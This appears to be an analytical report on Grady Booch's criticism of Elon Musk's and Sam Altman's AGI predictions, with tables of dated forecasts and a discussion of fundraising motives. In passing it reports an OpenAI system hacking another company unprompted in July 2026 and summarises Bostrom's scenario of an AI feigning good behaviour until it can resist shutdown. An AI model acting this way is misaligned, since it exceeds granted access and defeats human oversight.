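# Grady Booch's criticism of Elon Musk's and Sam Altman's AGI claims

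## What Musk and Altman predicted about AGI

Grady Booch (born 1955) is an American software engineer. In the 1990s he and Ivar Jacobson and James Rumbaugh created the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard set of diagrams for describing how software fits together. He was chief scientist of Rational Software from its founding in 1981 until IBM bought the company in 2003, and Chief Scientist for Software Engineering at IBM Research from 2008 until he left in December 2025. For years he has publicly disputed, and often mocked, predictions that machines will soon match or surpass human intelligence, including those of Elon Musk and Sam Altman.

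Musk and Altman usually predict artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that matches or exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence means a system far more capable than any human in nearly every field. The technology behind the current forecasts is the large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. ChatGPT, Grok and Claude are all built on LLMs.

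Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Musk co-founded OpenAI with him in 2015, left in 2018, and in 2023 announced his own AI company, xAI, which makes Grok. He also runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX.

Musk and Altman do not mean quite the same thing by AGI. OpenAI's definition, which TIME quoted in January 2025, is "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Musk has used at least two others, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Mocks Elon Musk’s AGI Claim to His Face*: in 2024, an AI "smarter than the smartest human", and in 2025, one that can do anything a human with a computer can do. A system could meet one of these definitions and fail another if, for instance, it handled most office work competently but was worse at mathematics than the best living mathematician.

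### Musk's dates

In mid-2022 Musk told Jack Dorsey, the co-founder of Twitter, that AGI would most likely be here by 2029. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, thought that was too soon. Gary Marcus, a scientist who has written about the limits of neural networks since 2001, had offered Musk a $100,000 bet against it, and other experts raised the pot to $500,000. To count as AGI, a system would have to pass at least three of five tests:

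- explain what is going on in a film
- answer questions about a novel
- cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description
- turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

Musk did not answer. The tests are a usable yardstick for the 2029 date, though only one side ever agreed to them.

In April 2024, Musk told Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that he guessed AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" and would exceed all humans combined within five years. Morris (2024) pointed out in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* that this took about four years off his previous forecast.

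Musk based his prediction partly on the growth of AI hardware. In the full remark, which Marcus reprinted in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, Musk said this hardware was growing tenfold every year, or perhaps every six to nine months, with software breakthroughs on top. Tenfold growth every nine months would multiply the hardware by about two hundred between the interview and the end of 2025. But Musk offered no rule for how much intelligence the added computing power would produce.

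Marcus offered to bet Musk $1 million that it would not happen, and the investor Damion Hankejh raised the offer to $10 million. Marcus wrote that Musk never replied and that Musk's staff did not answer the Wall Street Journal's question about the bet.

The next month Logan Kilpatrick, a product head at Google, asked how long it would be until AGI. Musk answered only "Next year", according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025). In 2024, he also said AGI would arrive "within two years".

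In September 2025, Musk wrote that xAI "has a chance of reaching AGI" with Grok 5, its coming model, and that he had never thought so before. TechRadar's *Elon Musk thinks Grok 5 might actually reach AGI* (2025) includes the post. In October he put the probability at "10 percent and rising". When someone praised that estimate, he replied that Grok 5 "will be AGI or something indistinguishable from AGI", and Landymore asked which of the two he meant.

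By December 2025 Musk was telling xAI's staff that the company could reach AGI within a couple of years, maybe as soon as 2026, according to a Business Insider report cited by Gizmodo.

Musk's 2026 statements are hard to reconcile. In July he said that AI may surpass human intelligence within five years, according to Ingham (2026) in *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years*. On 31 August he said AI would be superhuman at "anything digital", excluding tasks that involve physical work, by the end of 2027. In late September he extended the forecast to all fields and gave the date as the end of 2027 or 2028, according to Mehta (2026) in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*. In July he may have meant all of humanity together, in which case that milestone had slipped from 2029 to 2031. If he meant a single person, he took more than three years off the date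 in about six weeks.

In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) read the August post as the April 2024 prediction with the year changed from 2025 to 2027. He repeated his offer of the million-dollar bet and, as before, got no reply. The newer claim is a bit more precise, because Musk explicitly excluded physical work.

### Altman's dates, and Brockman's announcement

Altman has given fewer and vaguer dates. According to Lockwood's list of AI forecasts, OpenAI suggested in May 2023 that superintelligence might be achievable within ten years. In September 2024 Altman wrote on his personal site that "it is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days (!)". Morris (2024) reported the line the same week in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*. Two thousand days from then is early 2030 and three thousand is the end of 2032,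 so this was roughly the window OpenAI had already given.

In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". Marcus disagreed in *Sam Altman thinks that AGI is basically a solved problem*. He listed faults that researchers had known about for years, such as models making mistakes when a familiar problem changes slightly, and argued that nobody had a principled solution to any of them.

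Later that month, Altman responded to rumours on X that OpenAI had secretly built AGI. The rumours had spread partly because OpenAI's own employees had been posting teasers. Altman said "we are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it", and told fans to cut their expectations "100x" (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*). This did not strictly contradict his earlier claim that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, since a company can know how to build something before it has built it.

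Altman (2025) went further in *The Gentle Singularity*, writing, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI advances so fast that people can no longer understand or control it, and an event horizon is the edge of a black hole, past which nothing returns. The essay also makes some of his most testable forecasts, that 2026 would likely bring "systems that can figure out novel insights" and that 2027 might bring robots that can do tasks in the real world.

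In August 2025 Altman called AGI "not a super useful term". Landymore noted that Altman kept using it, and that he had called GPT-5 "generally intelligent" before its launch that summer.

By July 2026, days after OpenAI's technology had hacked another company on its own, Altman was claiming that the singularity had arrived, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). About a month later, he told the journalist Alex Heath that a year earlier he had not expected "a short-term trajectory to superintelligence", but now thought it might happen. Marcus quoted the remark as an example of soft interviewing. The remark is also hard to reconcile with Altman's 2025 essay, in which he wrote that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence".

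OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the plainest claim about AGI when he said, at the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, that he personally thought "we're there". *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) makes clear that OpenAI did not officially call the model AGI. Brockman also hedged, calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He said that the term no longer had contractual consequences, as it once had in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. He then ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) summed up the answer to whether AGI had arrived as "yes-ish".

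Altman has since talked more about limiting superintelligence than about predicting when it will arrive. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that on 30 November he and Brockman asked AI labs to agree on how smart it may get, with safeguards in place before each increase. Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Altman's stated reason was that people must stay in control of the future.

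On a podcast released on 6 December, Altman said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". He gave no date, and Sanders (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that he told the hosts he could not make a confident prediction about 2029. If ABC News reported his view accurately in July, he had said then that the singularity was already here.

### Which predictions have an answer

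| Who and when | Claim | Deadline | Outcome by early December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2022 | AGI most likely by 2029 | 2029 | Not yet due | Wadhwa and Marcus |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI "smarter than any one human" | Around the end of 2025 | Missed | Morris |
| Musk, May 2024 | AGI "Next year" | End of 2025 | Missed | Gizmodo |
| Musk, September 2025 | xAI "has a chance of reaching AGI" with Grok 5 | None | Too weak to score | TechRadar |
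| Musk, October 2025 | Grok 5 "will be AGI or something indistinguishable from AGI" | None; tied to the model | No agreed test | Landymore |
| Musk, December 2025 | xAI could reach AGI, maybe as soon as 2026 | End of 2026 for the early date | Early date due within weeks | Gizmodo |
| Musk, August 2026 | Superhuman at "anything digital" | End of 2027 | Not yet due | Marcus |
| Musk, September 2026 | AI could outperform humans in all fields | End of 2027 or 2028 | Not yet due | Mehta |
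| Altman, September 2024 | Superintelligence possible in "a few thousand days" | Roughly 2030 to 2032 | Not yet due | Morris |
| Altman, early January 2025 | "confident we know how to build AGI" | None | No way to check until somebody builds it | TIME |
| Altman, 20 January 2025 | No AGI next month; cut expectations "100x" | February 2025 | Correct | Nolan |
| Altman, 2025 | Systems with "novel insights" likely in 2026 | End of 2026 | Came true | Altman |
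| Altman, August 2025 | AGI "not a super useful term" | None | A view of the word, not a forecast | Landymore |
| Altman, July 2026 | The singularity has arrived | Already here | No agreed threshold | ABC News |
| Brockman, September 2026 | On AGI, "we're there" | Already here | Depends on the definition | Horne |
| Altman, December 2026 | "on the eve of the singularity" | None | No agreed threshold | Sanders |

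Musk's two predictions for the end of 2025 failed. The best evidence is his own statement to his staff in December 2025 that AGI could arrive as early as 2026. He had presented the April prediction as a guess rather than a promise, using the words "my guess" and "probably". His May reply was unhedged and made a very strong claim. As Marcus argued at the time, a single intellectual task that the best humans can do and AI cannot would be enough to disprove it.

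Altman's forecast that AI would produce novel insights in 2026 came true. AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and Landymore, who is no admirer of Altman, described the mathematical world as in disarray over it. Altman's forecast was a much smaller claim than AGI, but he got the year right, and anyone who dismisses all of these forecasts has to account for that.

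Musk moved his predicted date for AGI from 2029 to 2025, then to perhaps 2026, and then to 2027 or 2028. In April 2024 the date was about 21 months away, and more than two years later, in August 2026, it was still 16 months away. He also changed his description of AGI, from AI that is smarter than any one person to AI that can do whatever a person can do with a computer.

Altman mostly changed the term he used. He was confident about AGI in January 2025, found the term not very useful by August, and was talking about superintelligence and the singularity by 2026. The change made his claims harder to check, because the singularity has no agreed threshold. AGI has no agreed definition either, which is a fair reason to avoid the term in forecasts.

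The early end of Musk's December 2025 forecast expires on 31 December 2026, and whether it proves correct depends partly on which definition of AGI is used. If Brockman is right about GPT-6 Astra, AGI arrived in 2026 and Musk's earlier prediction of 2029 was too late. Musk's forecast about xAI would still be unresolved, because Astra belongs to a rival.

A clearer test comes at the end of 2027. Musk said "anything digital", so he would be wrong if skilled people still beat the best AI at even one digital task.

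## What Booch has said about Musk and Altman

In 2017 Booch told a TED audience that Musk was wrong about whether a superintelligence would be dangerous. Nine years later, he said on a podcast that Musk and Altman were off base in their predictions, but he spent only a few sentences on the subject and did not say which predictions he meant.

### The TED talk

TED posted Booch's talk *Don't fear superintelligent AI* in February 2017. Booch was at IBM and had been working on an engineering problem for NASA's mission to Mars. A radio signal takes 13 minutes on average to travel between Earth and Mars, too long to wait for help from Houston, so the plan was to put mission control inside the spacecraft. Booch said this called for something very like HAL 9000, the computer that turns on its crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, "but without the homicidal tendencies".

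Booch told an audience that engineers could make systems that converse in ordinary language, set goals, carry out plans and learn along the way, but that they still had to learn how to give a machine an ethical foundation. He was trying to make a machine that offered "the illusion of intelligence", not a sentient one.

Booch said people should not fear such a machine, mainly because engineers teach these systems by example, and the examples carry human values. In his view, an AI legal assistant that learns a body of law also learns the mercy and justice in it. He would trust a system like that at least as much as a well-trained human. He was not worried about lone attackers either, because he thought the training took far more resources than any individual has.

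Booch then discussed the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) warns that such a system could threaten all of humanity. In Booch's summary, Bostrom expects these systems to develop an insatiable thirst for information, learn how to learn, and eventually find that their goals are contrary to human needs. Booch said that Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking supported Bostrom, and that, "with all due respect to these brilliant minds", they were "fundamentally wrong".

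Booch spent about a minute on his reasons. The main one was that "super knowing is very different than super doing". He argued that HAL could threaten its crew only because it controlled every part of the ship, and that a superintelligence would need the same control over the whole world. He said nobody was building AIs that direct the weather, the tides or "capricious, chaotic humans". A superintelligence would also have to compete with human economies for resources, he said, and people could always unplug it in the end, though he joked "don't tell Siri this".

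Bostrom's book has replies to some of this. A system might behave well while people can switch it off, then stop once it is strong enough to resist. It might also understand human values perfectly without acting on them. Booch told the audience he had no time to go through the whole argument, and he addressed neither point.

Booch's point about control is also dated now. In July 2026, OpenAI's technology hacked another company on its own. That falls far short of dominion over the world, but an AI system did gain access that nobody gave it, a possibility the comparison with HAL leaves out.

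In the talk, Booch neither predicted when AGI would arrive nor responded to anyone else's prediction. Musk made his prediction of AGI by 2029 five years later, and the talk mentions neither Altman nor OpenAI, where Musk and Altman were still working together. Booch called worrying about superintelligence at the time a "dangerous distraction" from questions computing was already raising, such as how to organise a society that needs less human labour. This suggests he thought superintelligence was far off, but someone could accept every reason he gave and still expect AGI by 2029.

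### His posts, and a jab at Musk's cars

Much of Booch's reputation for mocking AI predictions comes from social media. In *AGI will not happen in your lifetime*, a dialogue with Booch from early 2023, Marcus wrote that the two had often retweeted each other's cynical tweets and sometimes teamed up against Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher. Marcus proposed the dialogue after disagreeing with one of Booch's tweets about AGI. In it, Booch used Musk's self-driving cars as an example of a problem that is "never just a matter of software".

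Booch had also become less relaxed about the consequences of AGI. He told Marcus he would be "frightened at how humanity would face" a synthetic intelligence that appeared within a single generation. This is closer to Musk's worry than anything in the TED talk, though Booch was thinking of how people, governments and large companies would behave. He asked, for instance, whether humans would treat the new minds as slaves.

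Posts in which Booch answers a particular prediction are much harder to document. A mirror of his Bluesky feed (2025) covers March to November 2025 and consists largely of sunsets, thoughts on sentience and notes for a documentary he is making about computing. In September and October, while Musk was saying that Grok 5 might be AGI, the posts on the mirror were about software architecture, Booch's book collection and a sunset. In November Booch compared AI hype to grift but named nobody.

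No source found for this report quotes a post in which Booch answers a dated prediction by Musk or Altman, or any remark he made about either man after GPT-6 Astra launched in September 2026. This is weak evidence that he said nothing, because he clearly argues online a good deal. He has said that he "bashed Dario many times on Twitter", referring to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Without quoted posts, the evidence for his views on Musk and Altman comes mostly from what he has said aloud.

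### The Oxide podcast, February 2026

The most direct source is *Software Engineering Past, Present, and Future with Grady Booch* (2026), an episode of Oxide and Friends, a podcast from the computer company Oxide. The hosts, engineers Bryan Cantrill and Adam Leventhal, openly sided with Booch. At the end, Cantrill thanked him for "taking on some of these loudmouths online".

Early on, Cantrill praised a 2014 conversation of Booch's, which Booch took to mean the TED talk. Booch recalled that Bostrom's book had annoyed him, that he had thought "this sucks", and that his message had been, "Elon, you're a dolt." He said the same of "Bill", probably Bill Gates, about whom he told a story a minute later. Two machine transcripts have "adult" instead of "dolt", but "adult" makes no sense in context.

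Booch's recollection is much ruder than his 2017 talk, in which he called Musk a brilliant mind who was wrong and did not mention Gates. Cantrill had been thinking of a different interview, Danaylov's *Grady Booch*, which came out in February 2014, some months before Bostrom's book. Booch's use of "dolt" in 2026 therefore summed up his old disagreement with Musk, and it still concerned Musk's fear of superintelligence.

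Booch mentioned Altman later, when the conversation turned to LLMs' effect on programming. He said "Sam and Dario of Anthropic" had "vastly overreached". He called Amodei's claim that software engineering is dead "demonstrably wrong", without explaining why, and added that Amodei was trying to sell a business. He gave no example of anything Altman had said. A summary accompanying one of the transcripts attributes the claim about software engineering to both men, but in the conversation Booch attributed it only to Amodei.

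Booch made the remark about predictions when Cantrill asked how to counteract people's fear of AI. He answered that doomerism gets a lot of press, which was why he went "head to head" with people like Ray Kurzweil, the futurist best known for forecasting the singularity. He called Kurzweil a nice guy who was "off base with regards to his predictions". He then added Musk, with whom he had "a lot of issues", and "Sam", and said the list went on.

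Booch said nothing else there about their predictions. He did not say whether he meant AGI next year, superintelligence in a few thousand days or something else.

Booch then said, more harshly, that he hated "self serving narcissists who are trying to push their agenda", and that there were more than a few of them at the moment. He did not say that he meant Musk and Altman. He had named them seconds earlier, but in a list that also included Kurzweil, whom he had just called nice.

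Booch had good grounds for saying Musk was off base, since both of Musk's forecasts for the end of 2025 had just failed, though Booch mentioned neither. His case against Altman was weaker, since none of Altman's dated forecasts had failed by then.

In 2017, Booch said he wasn't worried about superintelligence because people could teach machines human values and could unplug them. In 2026 he gave a different reason, saying that LLMs are "architecturally incapable" of abductive reasoning, which means inferring the best explanation for a set of observations. He worried instead about billionaires who might use AI to gain power.

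If LLMs cannot reason in this way, and AGI requires it, then building bigger LLMs will not produce AGI by any date, including those Musk and Altman gave. Booch did not draw that conclusion about either man on the podcast. He also said, when talking about Kurzweil, that there was "no substance in it whatsoever" of the singularity. That criticism would also apply to Altman, who had written eight months earlier that the takeoff had started.

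### The reply to Dario Amodei

Booch was much more specific in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The third golden age of software engineering* (2026), a podcast episode released three days before the Oxide one, in which he answered a single claim at length. The host, Gergely Orosz, quoted Amodei as saying that software engineering would be "automatable in 12 months". The Pragmatic Engineer also links to a news report whose headline gives a range of six to twelve months.

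Orosz said he took the claim seriously because about a year earlier Amodei had predicted that AI would soon write around 90% of code, which Orosz had thought silly until it came true. Booch did not dispute that the prediction had come true.

Booch began by saying that Claude was his "go-to system" and that he had used it for work in JavaScript, Swift, PHP and Python, largely to find his way around unfamiliar code libraries. He then pointed out that Amodei runs a company that needs to make money. After that, he called the prediction "utter bullshit", which he described as a scientific term, and began to give his reasons.

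Booch's first objection was that Amodei misunderstands what software engineers do. Code is one of their tools, but their job is to balance competing demands: what the hardware can do, what the project costs, how many people are available, what the law allows, and whether anyone should build the thing. Booch said nothing Amodei or his colleagues talked about dealt with those decisions. He said AI was automating the lowest level of the work, much as compilers did when they began translating programs into machine instructions in the 1950s.

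His other reason was that systems such as Cursor, an AI code editor, had trained mostly on problems that programmers had solved repeatedly, especially for websites. Booch reworked a line from *Hamlet* to say that there was more in computing than Amodei's philosophy had dreamt of.

He illustrated this with a project of his own, an interactive diagram like one he had seen on a museum's website, where visitors can explore the connections between Victorian engineers. The museum's diagram used D3, a JavaScript library he did not know. He asked Cursor for the simplest possible version, with five nodes, studied the code, and then described the changes he wanted in English. Booch called this a breakthrough, but said it worked only because people had done the same sort of thing hundreds of times before.

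Booch's first argument is strong but limited. A prediction about writing code is not a prediction about software engineering. But Booch did not show that AI is unable to weigh costs or legal limits, only that Amodei had not talked about this.

The second claim now looks too strong as a general limit on AI. Nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis before 2026, so the proof makes it harder to argue that these systems only repeat familiar work. It does not settle what AI can do with a hospital's records system, because a proof is not software and has the advantage that experts or a computer can check it.

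In his comparison with compilers, Booch accepted a fair amount of automation but rejected the claim that it would be complete. He told Orosz that programmers in the 1950s were wrong to insist that no machine could write code as tight as theirs, but that the profession grew anyway because it moved on to harder problems. He expected the same again, with some losses. People who maintain the systems for testing and releasing software would need new skills, and some who build simple apps would lose their jobs.

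Amodei's twelve months end in January 2027, if he made the prediction at Davos in January 2026, as Booch believed.

### Ridicule and argument

"Dolt" is plain ridicule. It gives Musk's supporters nothing to answer, and Booch could have said it just as easily if Musk were right. "Off base" is at least a judgement that events can confirm or refute, but Booch gave no reason for it. "Utter bullshit" is as rude as either, but Booch gave an argument with it that readers can check.

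Booch's comments on record about the dates Musk and Altman have given for AGI are nearly all judgments, with little supporting argument. He argued about the danger of superintelligence in his TED talk and about one profession in his reply to Amodei.

Some of Booch's reply to Amodei also applies to Musk. In August 2026 Musk predicted that AI would be superhuman at "anything digital" by the end of 2027, and software engineering is digital work. Booch says the job consists largely of weighing cost, law, ethics and the limits of the machine. If he is right, and skilled engineers still do that better than the best AI in December 2027, that alone would make Musk's forecast wrong.

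The same argument is much weaker against Altman. Under OpenAI's definition, AGI only has to outperform humans at "most" economically valuable work, so a system could qualify and still be worse than Booch at software engineering.

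## The charge that AGI predictions serve marketing and fundraising

Booch thinks company leaders keep predicting AGI because they have something to sell. Booch (2025) posted in November that "any sufficiently advanced AI hype is indistinguishable from grift," adapting Arthur C. Clarke's line about advanced technology and magic. In early 2023, he told Marcus that "AGI", much like "singularity", was often best used for selling books or naming clickbait articles. He said much the same about the singularity on Oxide and Friends in February 2026, and added that level-headed people don't get on Fox News.

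On that podcast he also said he was not worried about superintelligence but about "the rise of billionaires who wish to use these things to increase their power". In one example that did not require AGI, he asked listeners whether they wanted to work for DOGE, the US government cost-cutting effort that Musk had led, writing software to pull tax records and find immigrants.

Booch's remarks combine three claims that need different evidence: that Musk and Altman profit when people believe AGI is near, that they predict it for that reason, and that the predictions are therefore false. He did not state the last claim explicitly. Even "indistinguishable from grift" could describe honest hype, since it only means that an outsider can't tell it from grift.

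### The money

Altman stood to profit. In 2019 an interviewer asked him how OpenAI would make money. He said he had no idea, but that he had made investors "a soft promise" that once OpenAI had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn them a return. When the audience laughed, Altman said he believed it. In *AI Generated Business*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Merchant (2024) uses the exchange to show that OpenAI could offer investors the prospect of AGI before it had a business model.

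Musk also needed investors. By mid-2025, xAI was spending a billion dollars a month more than it earned, according to Air Mail. In January 2026, Musk told the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI could be smarter than any human by the end of the year. SpaceX bought xAI early that year and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

It is harder to establish whether Musk and Altman made their predictions to raise money. The prediction closest in time to a fundraising effort is Musk's April 2024 forecast that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Ma (2024), in *Elon Musk’s friends are reportedly looking to help raise $3 billion*, described talks on 6 April that could value xAI at $18 billion. Three days later, Morris reported the forecast and noted that Musk was trying to persuade investors to put billions into the company.

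By 25 April, xAI's funding round had grown to $6 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Startup Said to Close In on $6 Billion Fundraising* (2024). xAI announced the round on 26 May (Malay Mail, 2024). That same month, Musk answered "Next year" when asked how long AGI would take.

So the round doubled in less than three weeks, and the forecast came during that time. But the Financial Times had reported in January, three months before the interview, that Musk was seeking up to $6 billion, although he denied that he was raising money. That is the amount xAI eventually raised. The company's final valuation, excluding the new cash, was $18 billion, the same as reported before the forecast. These figures therefore don't show that the forecast helped.

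Altman's essay *The Intelligence Age*, which put superintelligence possibly "a few thousand days" away, came out about a week before OpenAI announced on 2 October 2024 that it had raised $6.6 billion at a $157 billion valuation. But reports in early September had already estimated $6.5 billion and $150 billion, according to Shacknews' *OpenAI secures $6.6 billion in funding, now valued at $157 billion* (2024). Even if the essay caused the whole increase over those estimates, it added 1.5% to the money raised and less than 5% to the valuation. These figures don't show whether the essay also kept nervous investors from withdrawing before they signed.

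Merchant argued that OpenAI usually brought up AGI "at crucial junctures in the company's fundraising history", or when it wanted to remind the press of the stakes. OpenAI made AGI central to its charter in April 2018, two months after it announced Musk's departure and a search for more funders. AGI came up again in 2019, when OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft.

Merchant also gave an exception, OpenAI's January 2023 statement on its $10 billion partnership with Microsoft, which did not explicitly mention AGI even though the deal was far larger. He worked from a timeline of selected statements rather than a count, and a company that raises money this often will make many of its statements around the time of a deal.

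The timing also has an innocent explanation. OpenAI says its leaders concluded in 2017 that building AGI would take billions of dollars a year, mostly for computing power. Both people who sincerely believe AGI is close and expensive and people who only want the money will predict AGI while raising money for it.

Musk's 2022 prediction of AGI by 2029 does not fit the charge well, because he did not yet have xAI to fund. His later prediction fits fairly well, since he moved the date four years earlier once he had the company. But ChatGPT had been released in between, which gave people with no financial interest in AI a reason to revise their dates too.

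### What declaring AGI was worth

For years OpenAI also had a contractual reason to declare that it had built AGI, which is different from predicting it. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, followed the clause from 2019, when OpenAI licensed its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Under the original terms, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would do so too early (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI (2025) announced a revision that October, and Microsoft (2026) another the following April.

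| Period | Who decided that AGI had arrived | What the decision changed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to October 2025 | OpenAI alone | Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology | Willison; Fortune |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | OpenAI, subject to an independent expert panel | The revenue share and Microsoft's exclusive rights would end, but Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 | OpenAI |
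| From April 2026 | No longer matters for the payments | OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030 regardless, up to a cap | Microsoft |

The original clause gave OpenAI a strong reason to exaggerate. Windows Central described claims that OpenAI had considered using the release of a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer to declare AGI early and cut its ties with Microsoft.

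But OpenAI never declared AGI under the clause. In January 2025, when OpenAI could still make that decision itself, Altman denied having built AGI. One reason may be that a 2023 agreement set a very high threshold. According to documents that Willison cites second-hand, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits for its earliest investors. OpenAI's annualised revenue in mid-2024 was $3.4 billion.

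By the time Brockman said "we're there" in September 2026, the payments no longer depended on AGI, so the contract can't explain his remark. He still had a commercial motive, because he was launching a product.

### Whether they believe it

Merchant sees no reason to doubt that Altman's 2019 answer was sincere, and he thinks many people at OpenAI clearly believe in the risks of AI. But he argues that describing a technology as all-powerful attracts customers and investors whether or not the speaker means it. This version of the charge is easier to defend than Booch's talk of grift, which suggests deliberate deception.

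Shortly before OpenAI's launch in 2015, Musk suggested in an email that the announcement should appeal more to the general public, because there was value in "having the public root for us to succeed". He wanted a longer, more technical version for recruiting. This is some evidence that he was calculating about how to present OpenAI, but not that he invented a forecast.

Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, made a harsher charge in *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025). He said companies had made big investments that "have to pay off". On this reading, their warnings about AI are also advertising. He paraphrased their message as "this is so dangerous that only I can operate it", which leaves everyone else dependent on them.

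Barfield also quoted Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on AI's future at Cambridge and offered a less cynical explanation. He said that people who are very optimistic about current methods are more likely to join the companies trying to build AGI. If so, their optimism predates their financial interest. He added that even if Altman was too optimistic about the date, AGI would be important enough to plan for.

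Musk's and Altman's statements from before they founded OpenAI support this explanation. Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, and in February 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Merchant is suspicious even of Musk's early warning, because Musk had invested in the AI lab DeepMind and tried to talk its founder out of selling to Google.

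Musk also gave his forecast under oath in April 2026, in his lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. He testified that he expected AI to be "smarter than any human" as soon as the next year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026). He had more reason to be careful in court than at Davos in January, and the date he gave in court was a little later.

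But it would be very hard to prove that Musk didn't believe his own forecast. The danger of AI was also part of his case against OpenAI, a competitor of his company xAI. He argued that people trying to make money from AI must not control it, then acknowledged that xAI is for-profit, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

Altman has sometimes lowered expectations, as when he told fans in January 2025 to cut theirs "100x". A chief executive who only wanted publicity could have let the rumours about secret AGI spread. Lockwood also observed that talk of superintelligence declined significantly in 2025. A critic could reply that modesty is also marketing because it builds trust, but if bold forecasts, warnings and denials all count as marketing, nothing Altman says could count against the charge.

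### What a motive can prove

A financial interest makes a forecast weaker evidence, but it does not make it false. Suppose a forecaster with nothing to gain would announce that AGI is close 80% of the time if it is, and 20% of the time if it isn't. A listener who initially put the probability at 50% should raise it to 80% on hearing the announcement.

Now suppose a chief executive who is raising money would make the same announcement 90% of the time if AGI is close and 80% of the time if it isn't. A listener who started at 50% should move only to about 53%. The announcement is very weak evidence that AGI is close, but it gives the listener no reason to go below 50%, so concluding that AGI is far away requires other evidence.

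John McCarthy said in 1973 that he coined the term "artificial intelligence" because he was trying to get money for a 1956 summer study. Merchant cites this as evidence that the term began as marketing. The term did begin that way, but the field still later produced working systems.

Some people without an AI company to fund also expect very capable AI soon. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. That year he estimated that AI would be smarter than people in 5 to 20 years, down from his earlier estimate of 30 to 50 years or more, though he said he had little confidence in the new estimate. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has also warned for years that AI could take control from humans.

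Neither man endorsed Musk's dates, and both could be wrong. But fundraising can't explain their worry, so it can't fully explain why people expect such systems soon.

### Booch's own interests

Booch has interests of his own, as his scepticism suited his employer at the time. He wrote the grift post while at IBM, which sells AI to businesses, and left the following month. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, puts the chance that current LLM-centred methods will deliver AGI at zero to one percent, according to eeNews Europe, yet he expects the technology to unlock trillions of dollars in business productivity. Krishna also doubts that Google and Amazon will profit from their data-centre spending (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *IBM CEO warns there’s ‘no way’ hyperscalers like Google and Amazon*).

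Booch's employment at IBM is probably not the main reason for his criticism, though, since he continued it after he left and no longer had an employer's position to follow.

Booch's profession gives him a bigger stake. He has spent about fifty years in software engineering, and much of his reputation rests on methods for designing software, so his expertise will lose much of its value if AI can soon do that work. His audience has a similar stake. He said on Oxide and Friends that many people come up to him afraid that computers will end their careers, and that he tells them to stay calm.

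Booch also has a competing idea, a design for a mind called Self. He told Marcus that he had "dabbled" in it, and complained that funding and corporate interests had left little room for approaches other than the one behind LLMs. On the podcast, he promoted his documentary about computing and what it means to be human just after warning listeners not to abandon their humanity to these systems.

Booch told Marcus, "in the spirit of full disclosure", that he had a "jaded and cynical view" of his field's optimism and was somewhat conditioned to be a contrarian. He stands to gain far less money than Musk or Altman, but a contrarian with his profession at stake might well call AGI distant even if it were close. That is a reason to discount his word too when he says AGI is generations away, so his case depends on his technical reasons.

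## Booch's technical case against near-term AGI

Booch gave his fullest technical argument in his written dialogue with Marcus in the second half of January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT came out and before GPT-4. This date is inferred from two sources. Marcus (2023), in *Sitemap*, lists the dialogue as his third post of that year, before one for Groundhog Day on 2 February. The dialogue also mentions CNET's error-filled AI articles, which Nieman Lab's *CNET’s article-writing AI is already publishing very dumb errors* (2023) covered on 17 January.

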